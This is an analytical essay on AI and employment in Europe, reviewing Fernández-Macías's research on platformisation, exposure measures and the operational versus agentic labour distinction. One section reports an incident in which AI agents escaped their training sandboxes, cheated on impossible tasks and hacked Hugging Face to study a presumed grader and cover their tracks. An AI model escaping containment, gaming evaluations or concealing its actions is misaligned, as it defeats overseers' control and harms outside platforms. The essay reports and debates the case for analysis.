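Newer evidence on institutions concerns the quality of jobs. Fernández-Macías and colleagues estimate that work through digital labour platforms has levelled off at 1% to 2% of employment in most of Europe. Platformisation in ordinary workplaces includes digital monitoring and algorithmic management (the use of software to assign, direct or evaluate work). The pandemic greatly accelerated it, when employers had to coordinate people working from home.

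The Joint Research Centre's AIM-WORK survey covered more than 70,000 workers in all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025. According to Fernández-Macías's website, over 90% use digital devices at work and a third use AI tools. He also reports that some types of platformisation are associated with worse working conditions.

*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal de Gante Martín, González Vázquez and Fernández-Macías, 2026) used the survey to compare countries. Some forms of platformisation were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in Central and Eastern member states. In Western member states, job quality was generally no worse. The researchers argue that this "stark contrast" suggests labour market institutions are key to preventing the harm.

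The case against determinism depends on this sort of variation, though it is in tension with the 2025 report's warning about countries with strong institutions. Both can be right if Western institutions have contained the harm so far but may not keep doing so as monitoring spreads. The average effect could also be neutral while particular groups are harmed, much as total employment can stay stable while welders are dismissed. In this survey, platformised workers in routine manual jobs more often had routinised and closely monitored work than those in intellectual jobs.

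### Institutions, industry mix or income?

That last finding suggests a different explanation for the contrast. Central and Eastern Europe has a larger share of its workers in factories, and if platformisation is harsher in a warehouse or on an assembly line than in an office, its workers would do worse even under identical labour law. Comparing workers in the same occupation and industry across countries would control for much of this difference. If the gap between East and West then disappeared, industry mix would be the better explanation, but if it remained, institutions would still be only one possible explanation.

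Income is harder to separate from institutions, because the Western countries are mostly richer and tend to have stronger collective bargaining. The survey's size is of limited help, since its 70,000 workers are spread across only 27 national systems of labour law, many of which resemble their neighbours. Countries where income and bargaining strength do not go together are more informative. In Slovenia, collective agreements cover most employees, while in Greece their coverage collapsed after the debt crisis. If bargaining protects workers, platformisation should do less damage in Slovenia than in its Eastern neighbours, and more in Greece than in the rest of the West.

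*Productive Robots and Industrial Employment*, by Kapetaniou and Pissarides, considers an institution other than labour law, the national innovation system, and finds that countries with weaker innovation systems replace workers with robots more readily. A country can have strong unions and weak research, or the reverse, so an East–West comparison cannot show which of the two matters.

Comparisons within a country hold national income and most law constant. Researchers could compare workplaces that use the same monitoring software but differ in whether they have a collective agreement, although unions may be strongest where conditions were already good. A better study would follow workers over time rather than survey them once. It would track them before and after a change in the rules, such as a new right to negotiate over monitoring, and compare them with similar workers whom the change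 did not affect.

Comparing a multinational's German and Romanian plants after it installs the same system in both would be another good test, particularly if researchers had measured autonomy and workloads beforehand. The factory case studies included both countries and found more monitoring and less autonomy in some plants. But they were designed to describe how automation happens, and they covered too few workplaces to estimate how much national institutions had changed the result.

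## Whether the argument holds for AI

Few Europeans work beside an industrial robot, which partly explains why robots changed total employment so little. AI is arriving in most occupations at once, so the robot results may be a poor guide to its effects.

In the 2025 report, Fernández-Macías and colleagues leave open whether AI belongs to the digital revolution or will start the next one, for which their other candidate is renewable energy. They see support for a new revolution in AI's very wide range of uses and its rapid gains in capability while costs fall. But they also describe AI's practical uses so far as an "incremental and, in some cases, marginal improvement" on earlier algorithms, often limited to leisure and some personal services. They see early signs that the current approach is reaching its limits, with newer models improving less while their costs and energy use rise.

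In their Social Europe column of October 2025, they ask whether the debate about AI and jobs might be "similarly misguided" to the one about robots. They suggest that AI will "perhaps" matter more for how employers coordinate and control work than for how many people they employ, but admit that the future could differ sharply from the recent past.

Calling AI's progress "incremental" looks much less accurate now than it did when the column appeared in October 2025. That month, Mazeika and colleagues published *Remote Labor Index*, which introduced a benchmark that tests AI agents on real freelance projects clients had paid for. It measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's, and the best agent at the time managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The increase doesn't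 settle the point about costs, since a developer can get better results by paying for more computing, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the technology is running out of possibilities.

The index measures what AI can do. It doesn't show that any client has stopped hiring freelancers, and if an agent falls short on more than half of its projects, somebody still has to check the work to find out which ones.

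How we read the employment figures also depends on whether AI is part of the digital revolution or the start of a new one. Fernández-Macías uses the theory of long waves, in which a new technology takes decades to spread through the economy. If AI is a late digital technology, the past thirty years are a fair guide to its effects. If it is the start of a new wave, the theory predicts small effects in 2026, and we can infer little from them about 2046.

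### Exposure and employment

Much of the public argument about AI and jobs relies on measures of exposure, which show how far AI abilities overlap with an occupation's tasks. Fernández-Macías helped build one such measure with Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, presented in *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (2021). They used worker surveys and an occupational database to describe occupations by 59 generic tasks. They then linked these tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, such as comprehension or logical reasoning, and the abilities to 328 benchmarks, the standard tests AI researchers use to compare systems. An occupation scores high if its tasks depend on abilities that attract a lot of AI research.

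Suppose a paralegal spends the day searching case law. That task depends on comprehension and search, and many researchers work on AI benchmarks for those abilities, so the paralegal's exposure is high even if nobody has built a tool for searching case law. Because the method links tasks to benchmarks through abilities, it can rate tasks for which no AI product exists yet. But it measures research activity, not success, and a benchmark can attract many papers because AI keeps failing it.

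According to the 2025 report's summary of the results, hardly any AI research up to 2018 was about dealing with people. Exposure came mostly from work with ideas and was higher in better-paid occupations. The JRC's update, *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), finds that exposure has since risen exponentially in every group of occupations but remains higher in skilled work than in elementary jobs. Doctors, technicians and managers top the JRC's list of exposed occupations, according to El Español's *Los empleos y habilidades más expuestos al impacto de la IA* (2026).

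An occupation's exposure to AI is not a forecast of job loss. AI may be able to do much of a doctor's information work, but the law restricts who may prescribe, patients want someone to talk to, and many health systems have waiting lists that would absorb any time saved. A translator might have a similar exposure score but none of these protections.

The size of the exposed group also depends on the measure. The International Labour Organization rated occupations by how automatable their tasks are. On this rating, about a quarter of the world's workers have some exposure but only 3.3% are in the highest category, according to Párraga Pérez (2025) in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*.

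Goodger and Wierzbicka write in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) that aggregate data do not yet show immediate job displacement. They cite the Yale Budget Lab's tracking of the American labour market and a Danish central bank working paper that uses monthly administrative records. The credit insurer Coface reached much the same view six months earlier in *The Next Automation Frontier* (2026). It wrote that AI is "almost nowhere in aggregate labour-market statistics", but that the first effects are appearing among younger, entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations and industries.

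In the best-known study of those young workers, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to follow employment by age and occupation. In the first version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones after generative AI spread, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Sceptics reply that the fall could also reflect the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' excessive hiring during the pandemic. The economists compared workers within the same firms, which controls for shocks that hit a whole company but not for those that make it cut junior programmers first.

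If the effect is real, headline figures would be slow to show it, because a firm can stop recruiting juniors without dismissing anyone. Goodger and Wierzbicka report that participants in a Brussels workshop named four signals Europe should watch: junior vacancies, exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in the structure of firms, and labour's share of GDP. They also note that AI companies hold the most reliable data on use, so researchers depend heavily on what employers report about themselves.

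Coface suggests that the calm is due to most employers still using AI to assist with existing work rather than reorganising around it. Fernández-Macías should recognise this from his own example of electric motors. If so, the present figures reflect the tools as firms now use them, and the 2025 column's "perhaps" remains about right for employment, even though its authors' report underestimated the technology.

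### Operational and agentic labour

In his work on robots, Fernández-Macías had argued that machines had not replaced workers on a large scale. In July 2026 he gave a more ambitious answer to the forecasts in *Can machines replace human workers?*, arguing that there is a part of human labour machines cannot replace at all. The paper's argument is based on definitions and uses no new data.

He divides labour into an operational component, which is carrying out steps that somebody can specify, and an agentic component, which is interpreting situations, exercising judgement, adapting and innovating. An insurance clerk does operational work when checking a claim against the policy's limits, and agentic work when noticing that the claimant's story makes no sense or deciding that an unusual case deserves an exception.

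He argues that machines can take over a job's operations but not its agency, so whether a job can be automated depends on how the employer has organised it, not on its task content. The insurer cannot automate the clerks' job while it lets them use their judgement, but giving them a script and forbidding exceptions removes the agency and leaves only operations, which software can perform. This argument goes further than his earlier work with Bisello, which described jobs by both their content and their methods, and counted social tasks as content.

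His historical case is Taylorism, the "scientific management" that the American engineer Frederick Taylor promoted around 1900. Taylor wanted managers to study each job, find the fastest way to do it and prescribe that method to the workers. A machinist who had chosen the tools and cutting speeds now followed an instruction card. Once the job consisted of following instructions, an engineer could design a machine to do it. Fernández-Macías concludes that employers have typically taken agency away from workers before mechanising their work.

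The word "typically" leaves room for exceptions, and AI may be a large one. Translators had never worked from instruction cards, and nobody reduced their judgement to rules before machine translation became good. The systems learned from millions of finished translations. This could still be called agency extraction, because the data contain the translators' past decisions. Even so, an employer no longer has to reorganise a job before automating it, and a record of skilled people doing it well may be enough.

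The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index raise the same difficulty. A client who commissions an animation or a product design normally specifies the result and leaves the method to the freelancer. If AI can complete two fifths of such projects to a professional standard, either it is doing some agentic work or the projects required less agency than people thought. Fernández-Macías could choose the second answer, but if he reclassifies work as operational whenever a machine succeeds at it, we cannot use the distinction between agentic and operational work to predict which jobs are safe.

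Fernández-Macías argues that AI extends what machines can do operationally but only simulates agency. A system with real agency could refuse and resist, as human workers can.

### The Hugging Face incident

Days after the paper's release, he had to explain a security breach that was awkward for his argument. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents in environments meant to isolate them. The agents found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet. In one set of cybersecurity tests, 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, and the agents cheated. No scorer existed that would read their working, but they assumed one did and would mark them down for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to learn how this supposed scorer worked and to cover their tracks.

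In his September column, Fernández-Macías writes that around 1,200 agents hacked the platform. That figure looks too high. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on a review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 700 of the 1,200 agents that communicated took part in the attack.

Fernández-Macías considers the agents' attack an act of obedience, though many people would call it a rebellion. The agents were extraordinarily capable and never questioned what they were told to do, although much of it was absurd. He defines agency as "the capacity to originate own goals" and finds none here. He argues that beings with their own goals would have refused the tasks or broken out "in order to be free", rather than attacking to hide their cheating.

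Fernández-Macías anticipates the objection that people also carry out absurd orders. He replies that the ability to refuse is what matters. Unlike the agents, a person who obeys a bad order has to overcome something, such as a value or a feeling of discomfort, and that is why we hold the person responsible.

A minority of them, however, declined to join on what they described as ethical grounds. Fernández-Macías answers that the same models refused in some runs and took part in others, which suggests only statistical variation. He is also unimpressed by agents that ended their own runs to help the rest. AI systems routinely start and stop copies of themselves, and in his view the word "sacrifice" only reflects the human-sounding language they are designed to use.

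He is probably right about the sacrifices. The reply about refusal is weaker, because people vary too. The same employee may follow a dubious instruction one day and object to it another, and we don't conclude that the objection was random. Variation between runs shows that the model's choice was not fixed, but the choice may still have depended on the reasons in its output.

Researchers could test this by giving a model the same task many times and changing only how much harm it would do to outsiders. "Statistical variation" would be a good description if the refusal rate stayed the same whatever the harm, but a poor one if refusals became much more frequent as the harm grew and persisted when refusing lowered the model's score. Fernández-Macías could still say that developers had trained the values behind the refusals into the model. But people get many of their values from parents and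 teachers, and we still think of those values as their own.

It is unclear what evidence Fernández-Macías would accept against his thesis. His column suggests one possibility, a machine trying to escape for the sake of freedom. That is an odd requirement, since many people with goals of their own are content to stay where they are. A model's stated wish to be free might also only imitate the many stories in which machines express one. If he counts every refusal as variation and every declared goal as imitation, no behaviour could count against his thesis. "Simulated" would then describe only what machines are like inside, and we could not infer from it which jobs they can do.

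Duarte (2026), in *AI Insurgencies?*, partly supports his interpretation. Duarte, who directs an institute of intercultural studies in Colombia, compared 98 of the agents' published messages with what scholars know about guerrilla groups. The agents had leaders, recruits and deserters, but their cause came from the grader that evaluated them. He calls them insurgent in their means but not their ends. Yet he also argues that the threshold they failed to cross is "sociological before it is cognitive", because they lacked a people to fight for and anywhere to desert to. Their situation could change, and Duarte sketches a future in which a group of agents finds its people among other agents.

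Part of the disagreement is about what "agency" means. In *Agency and Agents*, Mollick (2026) defines it as "the initiative to act" and treats the incident as the most important evidence that AI now has it. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook describes AI systems as having some of the properties that make up agency and lacking others, rather than as either tools or full agents. Crook's description seems the most useful for thinking about work, because a job may need only some of those properties.

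### Do employers need real agency?

Fernández-Macías uses "agency" in two ways. In the paper, the agentic part of labour is interpretation, judgement and adaptation, while in the column, agency is the capacity to originate goals. A system might manage the first without the second. The Hugging Face agents seem to have done so, since they adapted ingeniously to obstacles while pursuing a goal someone else had set. To show that machines can't do agentic work, he needs to show that good judgement depends on having goals of one's own.

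An employer may not care whether an AI system could have refused. If a system decides unusual insurance claims as well as an experienced clerk and costs far less, the insurer has little reason to ask. It may even prefer a system that can't refuse, since employers have tried for centuries to get workers to do as they are told.

The incident gives the other side some support. An employee given an impossible task would normally tell the boss, and the willingness to say "this makes no sense" saves companies from expensive mistakes. But that is an argument for reliability, which a system could provide by reporting impossible tasks, whether or not it had goals of its own.

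The column's reply is that if AI systems cannot originate goals, accountability stays with the people who define the systems' goals and operating limits. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* similarly argues that those who designed, bought and configured recruitment software must answer for it. This principle is sound for courts, but it protects few jobs, because one manager can be responsible for software that does the work of fifty clerks.

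Checking AI's output may need more people. In *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, Trattner (2026) describes a customer-service bot that IKEA introduced in 2021. By the summer of 2026, it handled nearly three quarters of the customers who used it. IKEA kept its 8,500 call-centre staff and retrained them over two years to take the hard cases and sell interior design by video. Trattner also cites a survey of more than 2,000 American workers in which 57% of managers had corrected or redone colleagues' work that relied on AI.

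IKEA is a good example of an employer using its discretion, as one would expect from Fernández-Macías's older argument. It is weaker evidence for a permanent human role, because the staff handle the work the bot can't yet resolve, and the share of such work has been shrinking.

His other reply is that employers are reluctant to let opaque systems organise work. The surveys suggest that reluctant employers adopt them anyway. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that nearly half of the EU employers in one survey distrust AI for staffing decisions, yet 42% already use it. *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (Tredger, 2026) suggests that the incident did not put businesses off either, although most of the professionals quoted work for security companies and have something to sell. Distrust may slow adoption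 and make employers keep more supervisors, but better systems would presumably reduce that distrust.

### A limit on what machines can do

Even if the paper is right, its conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. Fernández-Macías argues that AI cannot fully replace human labour while keeping its productive value, but Frey and Osborne never forecast full replacement. If AI took over the operational part of most office jobs, employers could combine the remaining tasks into far fewer jobs. That could cause mass unemployment without contradicting his thesis.

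He seems to see this, because one of the two futures he describes looks much like it. In that future, a few people hold all the agency while operational systems carry out the rest. He calls this dystopian but conceivable. In the other future, AI extends the capacities of individual workers. He thinks this would require treating AI as a public good instead of a private corporate asset.

He also makes a different kind of argument in the paper. Earlier he said that law, bargaining and management decide what happens to work, so nobody can predict the future from a list of technical capabilities. Now he says that machines can perform one component of labour and not the other, a limit he did not set in his 2018 report. Employers decide how much agency a job contains, but neither they nor governments can change that limit. The limit is a claim about technology, like Frey and Osborne's list of things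 computers did badly, and progress in AI could overturn it in the same way.

Fernández-Macías's case about ownership doesn't depend on machines being limited to the operational part of jobs. Whether AI belongs to a few companies or to the public would affect workers' lives a great deal even with that limit, and more if machines could do entire jobs.
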